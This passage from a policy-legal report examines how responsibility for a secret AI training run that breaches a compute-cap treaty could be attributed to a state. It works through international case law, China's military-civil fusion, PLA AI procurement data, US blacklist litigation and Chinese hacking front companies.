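The judges nevertheless held Albania responsible in 1949. They reasoned that a state's exclusive control of its territory can make it impossible for the victim to get direct proof, so the victim should be freer to rely on inference and circumstantial evidence. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and experts who visited the coast concluded that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines there. The court inferred that Albania must have known about the minefield, and Albania had not warned the ships.

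Under *Corfu Channel*, control of territory does not by itself prove that a state knew what was happening there, and it does not shift the burden of proof to the accused state. Any inference that the state knew must leave no room for reasonable doubt. In the same case, Britain refused to hand over some of its naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court did not hold the refusal against it.

Bosnia faced a similar problem in 2007. Serbia had blacked out parts of the records of its Supreme Defence Council, and Bosnia asked the judges to order full copies or shift the burden of proof. They did neither, observing that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence from the criminal tribunal. Al-Khasawneh thought the court should have demanded the documents or been more willing to draw inferences. His position seems more reasonable, at least where the missing pages are likely to show who gave the orders.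 But governments often have legitimate reasons to keep defense records secret, and a rule that punished every refusal would encourage accusations designed to obtain them.

Investigators might be able to infer from chip deliveries, electricity use and the presence of military guards that a government knew about a hidden training run. Inferring that the government had ordered it would be much harder. In *Corfu Channel*, the judges inferred only that Albania had known about the mines, and they never found out who had laid them.

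### Failing to stop a company

Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop harmful acts by private parties under its jurisdiction. A state that breaches this duty is responsible for its own failure, but the private act does not become an act of the state. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ referred to every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. The court held Albania responsible because it knew about mines in its waters and did not warn approaching ships.

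In a 2007 judgment, the International Court of Justice interpreted the Genocide Convention's duty to prevent genocide as a duty to try, using all means reasonably available. A state does not breach it merely because the effort fails. How much a state must do depends on what it knows and how much influence it has over the people involved. The duty begins once the state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. A state that did not try cannot defend itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed anyway.

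Bosnia won on this ground. The Yugoslav leadership had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other government did, and it must have known that the capture of Srebrenica created a serious risk, but it had not shown that it did anything to prevent the killings. The US general Wesley Clark testified in another trial that President Slobodan Milošević had told him, referring to Mladić, "I warned him not to do this, but he didn't listen to me." Milošević denied saying it. If he said it, the remark would suggest that he knew about the danger, but it would also be evidence against effective control.

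Due diligence is a weaker ground partly because the remedy can be limited. The court ordered no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the massacre, because Bosnia had not shown that the killings would have been avoided if Yugoslavia had done its duty. The court considered it enough to declare formally that Serbia had broken the convention. The duty also depends heavily on the treaty. The judges said they were not deciding whether states have a general obligation to prevent private parties from breaking international law, so it would be unwise to rely on such an obligation when drafting a compute cap.

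Under Article 14 of the Commission's rules, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens. A government that ignored a company's preparations for an illegal run would not yet have breached such a duty, though it might have breached other commitments, such as one to inspect data centers.

### What treaties can change

Governments can agree on different rules. Article 55 of the Articles on State Responsibility gives priority to special rules of international law, including those in a treaty. The best-known example for private companies is Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which makes states internationally responsible for "national activities" in space, whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. It also requires states to authorize and continuously supervise private space activities.

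Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty was a Cold War compromise. The Soviet Union wanted to reserve space activities for states, while the United States wanted to allow private companies. The treaty let companies operate in space but made their governments responsible for their activities. If a private satellite operator broke the treaty, another state would not have to prove that the operator's government had ordered the breach.

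Lawyers disagree about how far a state's responsibility for private space activities extends under the Outer Space Treaty. On a broad reading, all such activities count as the state's own conduct. On a narrower one, the state must ensure that companies comply with the treaty, but not everything they do counts as its own conduct. The text supports the broad reading fairly well, because it mentions responsibility for private activities separately from the duty to ensure compliance. However, it does not define "national activities", so it is unclear which state is responsible for a company incorporated in one country, owned in a second and launching from a third. Some researchers want to apply the treaty's model to AI, where developers that rent computers abroad would raise the same difficulty.

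The biological and chemical weapons treaties rely on states' duty to prevent violations. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each state to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the development or production of biological weapons on its territory, or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention more specifically requires states to pass criminal laws against private violations, apply those laws to their citizens abroad, and not permit prohibited activities in any place under their control.

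The case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, shows the limits of these duties. The sect tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, more than a decade after Japan joined the Biological Weapons Convention. No government is known to have accused Japan of breaking the treaty by making biological weapons, and such a charge would have been strange because the sect was hostile to the Japanese state. A critic could at most have asked whether the police should have acted sooner. Under a broad version of the space treaty's rule, Japan would have been responsible for the sect's weapons work even if the police had done everything possible.

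The stricter rule may have been easier to accept for space because in 1967 very few organizations could launch anything, and a launch was hard to hide from the government of the country where it took place. Biological and chemical work goes on in thousands of laboratories and factories, so governments would take a much bigger risk by promising to answer for all of them. Large AI data centers are more like launch sites in this respect, but smaller clusters are more like laboratories.

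### One training run, four arrangements

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP, and a company in State A secretly trains a model with 10^25. At the chip speed used earlier, the run would need about 1,300 H100s for 90 days. State B, another party to the treaty, discovers the run. The treaty forbids each state to exceed the cap and requires it to take reasonable steps to stop others from doing so, but has no special rule on attribution.

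| Arrangement | What State B must prove | Has State A broken the treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| The company is a ministry's front | It is legally part of the state, is completely dependent on it, or acted on its instructions | Yes, the run is State A's own act |
| A genuine company works under a secret state contract | The state instructed the company to do this run, or effectively controlled it | Yes, the run is State A's own act |
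| Officials know and silently approve | They knew of the risk, could have acted and did not | Yes, by failing to prevent the run |
| The company acts alone | The state should have known of the risk and failed to take reasonable steps | Only if State B can prove this |

State B has a strong legal case over the front company if it can get the evidence. If the company is really an office of the ministry under another name, Article 4 applies. If it is legally a separate company, State B could try to show complete dependence by proving that the ministry supplied its money and staff and made all its decisions. The ICJ accepts this argument in exceptional cases because states could otherwise escape responsibility by acting through bodies that are independent only in name. State B would then not need evidence that the ministry ordered this particular run. State A also could not avoid responsibility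 by saying that the ministry had authorized a smaller run, because under Article 7 a state is responsible for its organs' acts even when they exceed their instructions.

The secret contract is a harder case, because the company has other customers and makes most of its own decisions. Article 5 is unlikely to apply, since training a model is not normally an exercise of governmental authority. State B would have to rely on Article 8, and the wording of the contract could decide the case. A contract that orders a run of 10^25 FLOP is an instruction to break the cap. If the ministry asked only for a good translation model and the company itself chose to exceed the cap, the Commission's commentary suggests asking whether the unauthorized conduct was incidental to the job or clearly went beyond it, which leaves plenty of room for argument. Proof that the ministry had paid the company would not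 settle that question.

Silent approval by officials does not amount to instructing or controlling the run, or to acknowledging and adopting it under Article 11. State A has still broken its duty to take reasonable steps if State B can show that officials knew or should have known about the run and had the power to intervene. If, after the run, the government publicly defended the company and took over the model for its own use, State B could argue that State A had adopted the run. The argument would be much weaker if the government used the model secretly, because Article 11 requires acknowledgment as well as adoption.

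If the company really acted alone, whether State A is in breach depends on how well it supervised its AI industry. A government that licensed data centers, checked chip purchases and followed up on tips might have done enough, even though the company fooled it. If there were clear warning signs and the government never checked, it would probably be in breach. If State A learned of the run while it was still under way, it would also have to try to stop it.

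Since State A can claim in any of these cases that the company acted alone, State B's safest course would be to accuse State A of ordering the run and, if that can't be proved, of failing to prevent it. Under a rule like the broad reading of the space treaty's Article VI, State B would have to prove only that the run took place and counted as State A's national activity. State A would then be responsible under all four arrangements, including the one in which it had honestly tried to enforce the cap.

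## How far does military-civil fusion bind private firms to the state?

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and defense industry, research and infrastructure so that each serves the other. It gives companies many reasons to work with the armed forces and some legal duties to do so, though most of those duties apply only in a war or emergency. The peacetime cooperation visible to outsiders looks mostly like ordinary contracting. Fusion has therefore made military ties common among Chinese technology firms, but such a tie does not show that the state directs a firm's work.

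### An old policy under changing names

Chinese leaders have been trying to connect the military and civilian sectors for almost fifty years. According to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers in 1978 to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the term "military-civil fusion" in 2007. Deng mainly wanted arms makers to help the civilian economy, while the newer policy also aims to bring civilian technology into the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

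Xi Jinping announced in March 2015 that military-civil fusion would become a national strategy, and the Politburo ratified the decision a year later, according to NDU Press' *Chairman Xi Remakes the PLA*. A central commission to run the policy followed in January 2017, according to The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*. Xi was its first director, and the provinces soon had their own commissions.

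The term then almost disappeared from public documents. Xi seems to have last used it in public in 2019, and the five-year plans of 2021 and 2026 leave it out, according to *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, an article in The Diplomat. Officials now prefer "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities". Xi used that wording at the 2022 Party Congress and in March 2023, as China Brief's *Xi Seeks to Reinvigorate Military-Civilian Integration* reported. Very similar wording appears in Article 4 of China's revised mobilization law, though it was not in that article in the April 2026 draft.

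China has probably kept the policy despite the new wording. Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration and the Building of China's Strategic Power*, reports that the fusion commission also oversees the "integrated" system. The Communist Party kept the fusion strategy in its charter when it revised the text in 2022, and at least one provincial fusion office was still operating in 2025. In January 2021 Guangdong province published a plan that barely mentioned fusion, but an appendix listed a forthcoming five-year plan for its "deep development", which the province never released.

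The article in The Diplomat argues that officials stopped using the term to hide the policy after American criticism and sanctions, but McFaul and colleagues consider the reasons unclear. The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) found that listed firms had also begun to obscure the name of a state fusion fund in their documents. A firm that stops mentioning fusion may therefore still be involved in it.

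### The channels

**Procurement** is the most visible channel. Since 2013 the government has introduced reforms to let civilian firms compete for military contracts. Companies can generally choose whether to bid, and they have good commercial reasons to. A public contract can lead to later work that the PLA awards by invitation, often at better margins than civilian sales, and registered military suppliers can receive subsidies. Thousands of organizations bid, as the CSET study below shows.

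**Licenses and security clearances** mostly control who may work for the armed forces. A company needs a license to develop or make items on the government's weapons list, and a secrecy qualification to handle classified work. The government cut the list from 755 items to 285 in 2018 to make entry easier, but newer firms still face high barriers, and state companies remain protected from competition for major weapons. Sichuan Tengden, a firm founded in 2016, makes a combat drone that McFaul and colleagues describe as one of the first complete weapons systems that a company outside the state sector is known to have supplied to the PLA.

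A clearance shows only that a firm can do secret work. But it makes the firm harder to investigate, because employees could be breaking the law if they discussed even a harmless classified contract with a foreign inspector.

**State investment funds** can buy shares in companies with useful technology. The national fusion fund started in 2018 with registered capital of about 56 billion yuan, or roughly $8 billion. Depending on the size and terms of its stake, a shareholder may be able to appoint directors and influence strategy. Sichuan Tengden received large investments from two regional governments. These investments suggest official support for the business, but they do not show who chose its individual projects.

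**Shared laboratories** let military and civilian researchers use the same equipment and staff. In June 2017, Xi asked for an overall plan for the joint use of infrastructure and key facilities, according to the English text in China Daily's *Deeper Civil-Military Integration* (2021). In 2016, a national marine laboratory in Qingdao and the navy's submarine academy had opened a joint laboratory led by a rear admiral. Its researchers fitted underwater gliders with acoustic sensors for hunting submarines. The laboratory later removed "military-civil fusion" from its name but continued the work.

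Both Qingdao partners were public bodies, so the case does not show how often private firms share facilities. There is some evidence that they do. In a 2019 report cited by Asia Times, the research firm Radarlock said that the carmaker BYD shared equipment with fusion zones and state arms companies.

**Communist Party organizations** exist inside many private firms. Party rules require one wherever at least three Party members work, and company law requires firms to provide the conditions for its activities. Neither rule gives a private firm's Party committee a general right to overrule the board. According to Party figures published in 2018, 1.88 million private firms, or 73 percent, had an organization at the end of 2017. But China had more than 27 million private companies that year, so the 73 percent must be a share of a much smaller group, probably one that excluded most very small firms.

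These organizations vary a lot in what they do. Some mainly hold study sessions and recruit members, while others include the company's top managers. A manager who is also a Party secretary could receive an instruction at a Party meeting and carry it out as a business decision, which would leave little for an investigator to find. This possibility is a reason to be cautious about treating an absence of written orders as evidence of independence, but it does not show that such orders are common.

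Article 7 of the 2017 **National Intelligence Law** requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. The law does not specify how much an agency can demand of a company or how the company could refuse. Requests would normally be secret, so the lack of well-documented examples is a poor guide to how often agencies make them.

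**Mobilization law** is more specific. The legislature revised the National Defense Mobilization Law on August 28, 2026, and the new version took effect on October 1, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). The Chinese text is in 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), a reprint on a Party website. Its duties depend on the circumstances:

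- In peacetime, organizations must complete the preparations that the law requires of them (Article 10). Those with military research or production tasks must keep the necessary equipment, technology, data and software in reserve and hold regular drills (Article 47).
- The state also "encourages and supports" other organizations to build up such reserves, and is supposed to make use of market mechanisms (Article 48).
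- Once the state has ordered mobilization, organizations with military tasks must deliver under their contracts, and their suppliers must put those needs first. The state compensates organizations with military tasks for direct losses (Article 49).

The legislature's standing committee normally decides on mobilization. But if a direct threat requires an immediate response, the government and the Central Military Commission can take the necessary measures while reporting to the committee (Article 14). The threat can be to China's territory, security or "development interests", and the last term is open to broad interpretation.

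Analysts broadly agree that the revision gives the state more power. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* points out that the government can now expropriate private property as well as requisition it. *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026*, from the US-based Institute for the Study of War (ISW), says the law probably extends requisition to situations short of war. *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), from the Polish research center OSW, describes the revision as a significant expansion but not a revolution. The law is too new for anyone to know how officials will use it.

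Article 47 could complicate a compute cap by creating spare capacity whose purpose is as ambiguous as that of the Soviet standby plants. The Chinese law does not mention AI training, but it could give a company with a mobilization task a lawful reason to hold chips and data it rarely used. If inspectors found them, the company could truthfully say the government had told it to keep them, and this would not show that anyone had ordered a prohibited training run.

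### What the procurement notices show

McFaul and colleagues provide the best public figures on how many organizations sell AI to the PLA. They used keyword searches and language models to find 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The "AI-related" category was broad and included language models, drones, simulators and data systems. The notices named 3,789 bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract.

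The researchers then looked more closely at the 338 organizations that had won two or more contracts. They credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organizations where they could, and sorted the winners using company websites and business registrations. They classified firms that did not report state ownership as "nontraditional vendors". The dollar values below leave out contracts whose notices gave no price.

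| Type of organization | Number | Contracts won | Published value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The figure of 410 is an estimate based on the published value, the average contract value and the share of notices without a price. Private-looking firms are now a normal part of the military market. Nontraditional vendors made up nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations and won more contracts than either of the other groups. But older suppliers still get most of the money. Nontraditional vendors received only about a quarter of the published value, and 11 of the 15 organizations with the most contracts were state companies or research institutions with defense links.

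The nontraditional vendors were mostly young and small. Two-thirds were founded after 2010, including 73 between 2015 and 2017, soon after Xi elevated fusion. The policy may have led to their creation, but China's civilian technology industry was also growing quickly in the same period, and McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether fusion is responsible for the trends they found.

Universities not known for military work also won contracts. Of the 51 universities that won at least two, 22 had a medium or low rating in an Australian tracker of defense links or did not appear in it. One, Beijing University of Technology, won a contract for a prototype that helps swarms of unmanned vehicles navigate together. Someone who relied on the tracker to find the PLA's suppliers would have overlooked this university.

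### What the notices leave out

A nontraditional vendor is a firm that did not report state ownership, though it may still have some. McFaul and colleagues say that many of these firms almost certainly have indirect, informal or hidden ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden is in this group despite receiving investments from regional governments. The group's largest winner, iFlytek Digital, had 20 contracts. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares, but the new ultimate owners were iFlytek executives.

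The study also excludes classified contracts, where a secret training run would most likely appear. Some early 2023 notices are missing, and just over a quarter of the notices give no price. For these reasons, the researchers do not claim that their data represents all of the PLA's AI purchases.

Even a complete notice may reveal very little about the job. One university won almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". A reader cannot tell from the title what the model does or how much computation the work needs. Notices also cannot show whether an official pressed a firm to bid, or which firms chose not to bid. The study counts only organizations that appear in military notices, so it does not measure what share of all Chinese AI firms sell to the military.

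The amounts suggest that most of these contracts were not for very large training runs. At the chip prices used earlier, an average nontraditional vendor's contract would buy about five H100s, which would need more than six years to reach 10^24 FLOP. This is only a rough guide, since the vendor could rent chips or use its own, but it is a reason not to assume that an AI contract with the PLA is a sign of frontier model training.

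A second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 public requests that the PLA made before choosing suppliers, from the same two years. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The requests were surprisingly specific about sensitive capabilities, probably because the PLA wanted to attract commercial firms that had not worked with it before. The requests are no longer available online, so a government can withdraw this kind of evidence once foreigners begin to use it.

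### Can the state commandeer any firm?

In October 2019 US Vice President Mike Pence said that military-civil fusion required all companies in China, including foreign ones, to share their technology with the military. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said in January 2020 that Chinese companies and researchers had to do so "under penalty of law".

Samantha Hoffman makes a more careful version of the argument in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*. She analyzed the April 2026 draft of the mobilization law and concluded that AI companies are accountable to China's wartime planning. On her reading, a model such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is legally "a mobilizable asset". In her view, this is true whether or not Moonshot took some of the model's capabilities from Anthropic, as a White House adviser alleged. She also thinks the requirement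 that important technologies be dual-use is permanent, because firms have to prepare before a war begins.

Hoffman's argument is persuasive about what the state could do in an emergency, but it does not show that Moonshot has done anything for the armed forces. Pompeo's claim is harder to defend, at least on the basis of the mobilization law. That law imposes peacetime duties for particular preparations and tasks, and it encourages wider participation, which would be unnecessary if firms were under a general order to hand over technology.

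The opposing view is that fusion is uneven, bureaucratic and often just a way to buy things. The PLA's behavior supports this. It advertises thousands of small contracts and offers suppliers better margins, which it would have less need to do if it could simply order any AI company to build what it wanted. Tang, in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, argues that China's five-year plans keep repeating the same policies because earlier reforms had limited effect. Procurement was still a problem in January 2026, when Liao and Arostegui's *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?* examined whether the latest plan would help.

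Chinese firms have sometimes resisted officials as well. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent were refusing to give customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. But regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant, Alibaba's finance affiliate, in November 2020, and fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the following April. The government gave other legal reasons for these measures, so they were not necessarily punishment for withholding the data. They do show how much pressure Chinese regulators can apply without using a military or intelligence law.

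The two views partly answer different questions. The first is about whether the government could force a company to obey, and for most Chinese companies it probably could. The second is about what usually happens, and the available evidence points mostly to bidding, subsidies and red tape. But that evidence comes largely from public contracts, so it could miss cases in which officials used compulsion.

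If a company secretly broke a compute cap, the government might have ordered it to, or the company might have acted on its own to beat a competitor. Evidence that the government can compel companies shows that an order was possible, but not whether one was given.

### How the United States compares

The United States also relies on private AI companies for military work, though it has no policy called fusion. According to Asia Times, citing the Congressional Research Service, the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Anthropic's Claude became the department's most widely deployed frontier model, and American forces used it in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

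The United States can also compel private firms, within limits, to serve national defense without owning them. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defense orders and put them ahead of other work. In October 2023 President Biden used the act in an executive order that made AI developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, a requirement that ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The act does not give the president unlimited power to take over a business, and lawyers disagree about whether it could force a developer to change a model.

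Government ownership is also becoming less unusual. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, mainly by converting subsidies into shares, without getting a seat on the board. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that month that officials were considering stakes in arms makers as well. A foreign government could cite such holdings as evidence of state control, much as Americans cite Chinese investment funds, but judging either claim requires knowing what rights come with the shares.

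A dispute between Anthropic and the US government shows that a developer can refuse an official demand in public. The company refused to remove restrictions on using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. News reports in February 2026 said that officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against it. In March the Trump administration declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred federal agencies from using Claude, according to Asia Times, which drew on an article in The Conversation. Anthropic sued in response.

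A Chinese developer would find it hard to fight its government so openly. This is probably the most important difference between the two systems, because courts and the press can give outsiders evidence that a company is not simply following orders. But the case does not show that American firms can easily stop working with the government. The government was willing to impose a serious penalty, and the armed forces reportedly kept using Claude to select targets in Iran after the ban.

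An American firm's resistance to the government can also stay secret. In 2007 Yahoo challenged an order to help with foreign intelligence surveillance. It lost in a secret court, and the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The public learned about the threat only when officials released the documents in 2014. For several years, outsiders could not have known that Yahoo was cooperating unwillingly.

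### What a military tie can tell an investigator

Military-civil fusion makes a firm's ties to the state a weaker clue that it is secretly breaking a compute cap, because many firms with no part in a secret program have similar contracts, investors or Party organizations. A military contract would be a more useful clue in a country where few companies worked with the armed forces. The 1,560 contract winners in the CSET data far outnumber the 188 firms on the US Defense Department's 1260H list of Chinese military companies, and they are only the ones that appeared in public AI notices over two years.

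The same is true of the most advanced American developers. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all received defense contracts in the same month, so the contracts could not help China decide whether Washington was behind a secret training run at one of them. Finding no tie would not settle the question either, because some Chinese companies have learned to hide their connections. Investigators would need evidence about the run itself, such as a payment for it or an official's request for the finished model.

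## What evidence has tied private firms to states?

Company records, leaked contracts, criminal investigations and official admissions have all tied private firms to states, but very little of this evidence shows that a state ordered a particular act. The US Defense Department publishes a list of companies it considers too close to China's armed forces, and several have challenged its evidence in court. Those cases are about a company's general ties. Investigators of Chinese hacking companies and Russia's Wagner group had a harder job because they wanted to know who was behind specific break-ins and attacks.

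### The 1260H list

Section 1260H of a 2021 defense law requires the Defense Department to publish an annual list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. Under the first of two tests, a company qualifies if the People's Liberation Army, the security services or certain government agencies own or control it, even indirectly, or if it acts as their agent or is affiliated with them. The agencies include the industry ministry and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which manages the central government's holdings in state companies.

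Congress added affiliation to these grounds in December 2024 and defined it as "close formal or informal association", according to *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). This standard is much easier to meet than control, because two organizations can associate closely without either directing the other.

The second way is to be a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defense industry. Judge Garcia (2026) describes the law's several criteria for this in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*. For example, a company may have knowingly received state help through programs that China's military planners started, or the Chinese government may have named it a "Single Champion", a title for leading manufacturers. Again, the department does not have to show that the company acted on the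 state's instructions.

The list began as a report to Congress, but since June 30, 2026, the department has been barred from signing or renewing contracts with listed companies. From June 30, 2027, the ban will extend to their goods and services anywhere in a contractor's supply chain, according to the National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update*. Listed companies also lose access to some funding from the departments of energy and homeland security. Other customers may leave too, although no law requires them to.

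The June 8, 2026 edition added several of China's best-known technology companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree. AP counted 188 entities in total, while the National Law Review counted about 200, perhaps because it treats subsidiaries differently. The Chinese embassy accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to CBS News' *Alibaba sues Pentagon over blacklist designation*. Beijing later announced sanctions on ten American companies with military business.

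### Alibaba's challenge

The Pentagon says Alibaba is affiliated with SASAC and contributes to China's defense industry through an affiliation with the industry ministry. Alibaba sued in June. It says it has an independent board, no military license and no relationship with SASAC. It does deal with the industry ministry, but its lawyers wrote, in a passage AP quoted, that "a regulator is not an affiliate." Every company operating in China, including American ones, must deal with the ministry.

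Alibaba has a good point that if the same ministry regulates every technology company in China, being regulated by it doesn't distinguish a military supplier from an online shop. But the Pentagon may be relying on a closer relationship than ordinary regulation, and the definition of affiliation includes informal ones. A more serious allegation, if true, has appeared outside the case. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba helped the Chinese military with operations against American targets. Alibaba denied the allegation, and the newspaper could not verify it.

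Alibaba has won one part of its case so far, which concerns lobbying rather than military ties. A separate law bars the Defense Department from doing business with any company whose lobbyists also work for a firm on the list. Forced to choose between Chinese clients and American defense contractors, lobbyists dropped the Chinese clients, Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting*. In July the government agreed to pause the restriction temporarily for Alibaba. On October 26 Judge Eumi Lee, in California, issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the department from enforcing the restriction over lobbying for Alibaba while the case continues.

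Judge Lee found that Alibaba would probably succeed in arguing that the restriction violated its First Amendment rights, according to Fakti (2026), a Bulgarian news site relaying Reuters. She declined to rule on the listing before examining the evidence behind the Pentagon's decision. Alibaba remains on the list, and no court has yet decided whether a regulator can be an affiliate.

### What the courts required

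American courts ask whether the department had "substantial evidence" for listing a company as a Chinese military company and whether it gave a rational explanation. They do not decide for themselves whether the company is one. Substantial evidence is evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate, which can be less than it would take to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Judges are especially deferential on national security. The table gives the main ruling in each case.

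| Company | Ruling | Standard the court applied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | March 2021, district court | Substantial evidence; Xiaomi had to show it would probably win | Injunction; removal in May 2021 |
| WuXi AppTec | August 7, 2026, district court | Rational explanation and substantial evidence; WuXi had to show it would probably win | Injunction; removal in November 2026 |
| DJI | August 14, 2026, appeals court | Substantial evidence, judged only on the department's own reasons | Partial win; DJI stays on the list |
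| Hesai | August 18, 2026, appeals court | Due process; no ruling on the evidence | Department must hear Hesai's response; the listing stands meanwhile |
| Alibaba | October 26, 2026, district court | Probable success on the free speech claim; no ruling on the evidence | Lobbying restriction lifted; Alibaba stays on the list |

Xiaomi, a phone maker, was on an earlier version of the list, which stopped Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon relied mainly on an award Xiaomi's founder had received from the industry ministry for his contribution to Chinese socialism, and on the company's investment in 5G and AI. The judge in Xiaomi's case noted that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the award and that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. He also read "affiliated" narrowly, as requiring effective control or common ownership, which the Pentagon had not shown.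 Congress has since written a broader definition, so the same argument would be weaker today.

WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for drug companies, won in court because the Pentagon had misread its own sources. A fund linked to a state aircraft maker had put 5.32 percent of its money into WuXi's shares, but the Pentagon claimed that the fund owned 5.32 percent of WuXi. WuXi calculated that the holding was worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001 percent of the company. The judge did not need to adopt that figure because the error was obvious from the sources.

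The Pentagon also alleged that WuXi had research partnerships with a military hospital and with universities that a defense agency supervised. It based all of this on one Chinese government list of approved drug studies, where WuXi or a subsidiary appeared only as a "third-party laboratory". A separate column listed the applicants to run the studies, including the University of Michigan. The US District Court for the District of Columbia observed that the Pentagon's logic would make Michigan a Chinese military company too.

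These elementary mistakes are worrying because the department had spent years looking at WuXi and had received detailed answers from the company. They do not prove that WuXi has no military ties. The department removed WuXi from the list in November but said it could add the company again, according to *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

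Little evidence can be enough to tie a firm to a state. When the Pentagon listed DJI, the world's largest drone maker, in January 2025, it relied on a news article saying that a Chinese planning agency had recognized DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers". The article said that such centers enjoy tax breaks and cash subsidies. DJI replied that the article did not prove it had received any, but the appeals court thought the Pentagon could reasonably infer that it had.

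DJI also argued that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell had the same status but were not on the list. The court rejected this argument because the department did not have to investigate every similar company before listing one. That rule is sensible for a blacklist, but DJI's argument still matters for attribution. More than 1,600 organizations share the status, so, like a common military contract, it is weak evidence that a firm is tied to the state.

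DJI won on one point. The Pentagon's report had a section on how DJI contributes to China's defense industry, but everything except the heading was blacked out in the public version. The lower court had assembled a justification from other parts of the report. Garcia held that judges cannot supply reasons on the department's behalf, and sent the question back for the lower court to review the classified version. The strongest evidence against DJI, if there is any, may therefore remain secret, and a foreign government would have no particular reason to accept it.

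Four days later the same appeals court ruled for Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. Garcia (2026) held in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* that the department must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before making a final decision. DJI had lost a similar claim only because it argued that the listing largely shut it out of its business, whereas Hesai relied on its automatic exclusion from government contracts.

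In Hesai's case, the Pentagon argued that a warning would give companies time to hide their links by moving assets into new entities or concealing their owners. The court was not persuaded, partly because Hesai was publicly traded and already knew it was on the list. The argument would be much stronger for a company that did not know it was under suspicion.

### Three Chinese hacking companies

In the hacking cases, investigators usually started with a known break-in to a computer network and traced it to the people responsible, then to their employer, and finally to the Chinese state. The evidence was strongest for the early steps and weaker for the later ones, although it improved from one case to the next.

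**Boyusec** was a small cybersecurity company in Guangzhou. In May 2017 Intrusion Truth, an anonymous group that investigates Chinese hackers, traced internet domains used in a series of attacks to two men listed in company records as Boyusec shareholders. The security company Recorded Future then examined Boyusec's partners, which included a government security-testing center in Guangdong that Boyusec had listed on its own website. The center was part of a national network that Recorded Future linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

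That November, after Boyusec had closed, US prosecutors unsealed charges against the two shareholders and a third man for hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the navigation company Trimble. In the indictment, prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government of involvement. They may have had evidence they preferred not to reveal, but the public case for state direction depended largely on Boyusec's work with a ministry's testing center, which does not show that the ministry asked for Siemens's files. The Chinese government usually responded to such charges by saying that it opposed all forms of hacking.

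Investigators found much closer ties at **Hainan Xiandun**, a company in Hainan province. In January 2020 Intrusion Truth reported that it was one of a group of local technology companies with overlapping contact details and similar job advertisements for people with hacking skills. The companies had little public presence apart from their recruitment, which made them look like fronts but did not show who was behind them.

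In an indictment unsealed in July 2021, US prosecutors accused three officers of the Hainan State Security Department, a provincial arm of China's Ministry of State Security, of using the company Hainan Xiandun as a front and managing its hackers and translators. A fourth man allegedly wrote malicious software and supervised other hackers at the company. The prosecutors said the group stole research and trade secrets from organizations in a dozen countries between 2011 and 2018. They also said staff at a Hainan university helped run the company, including its payroll.

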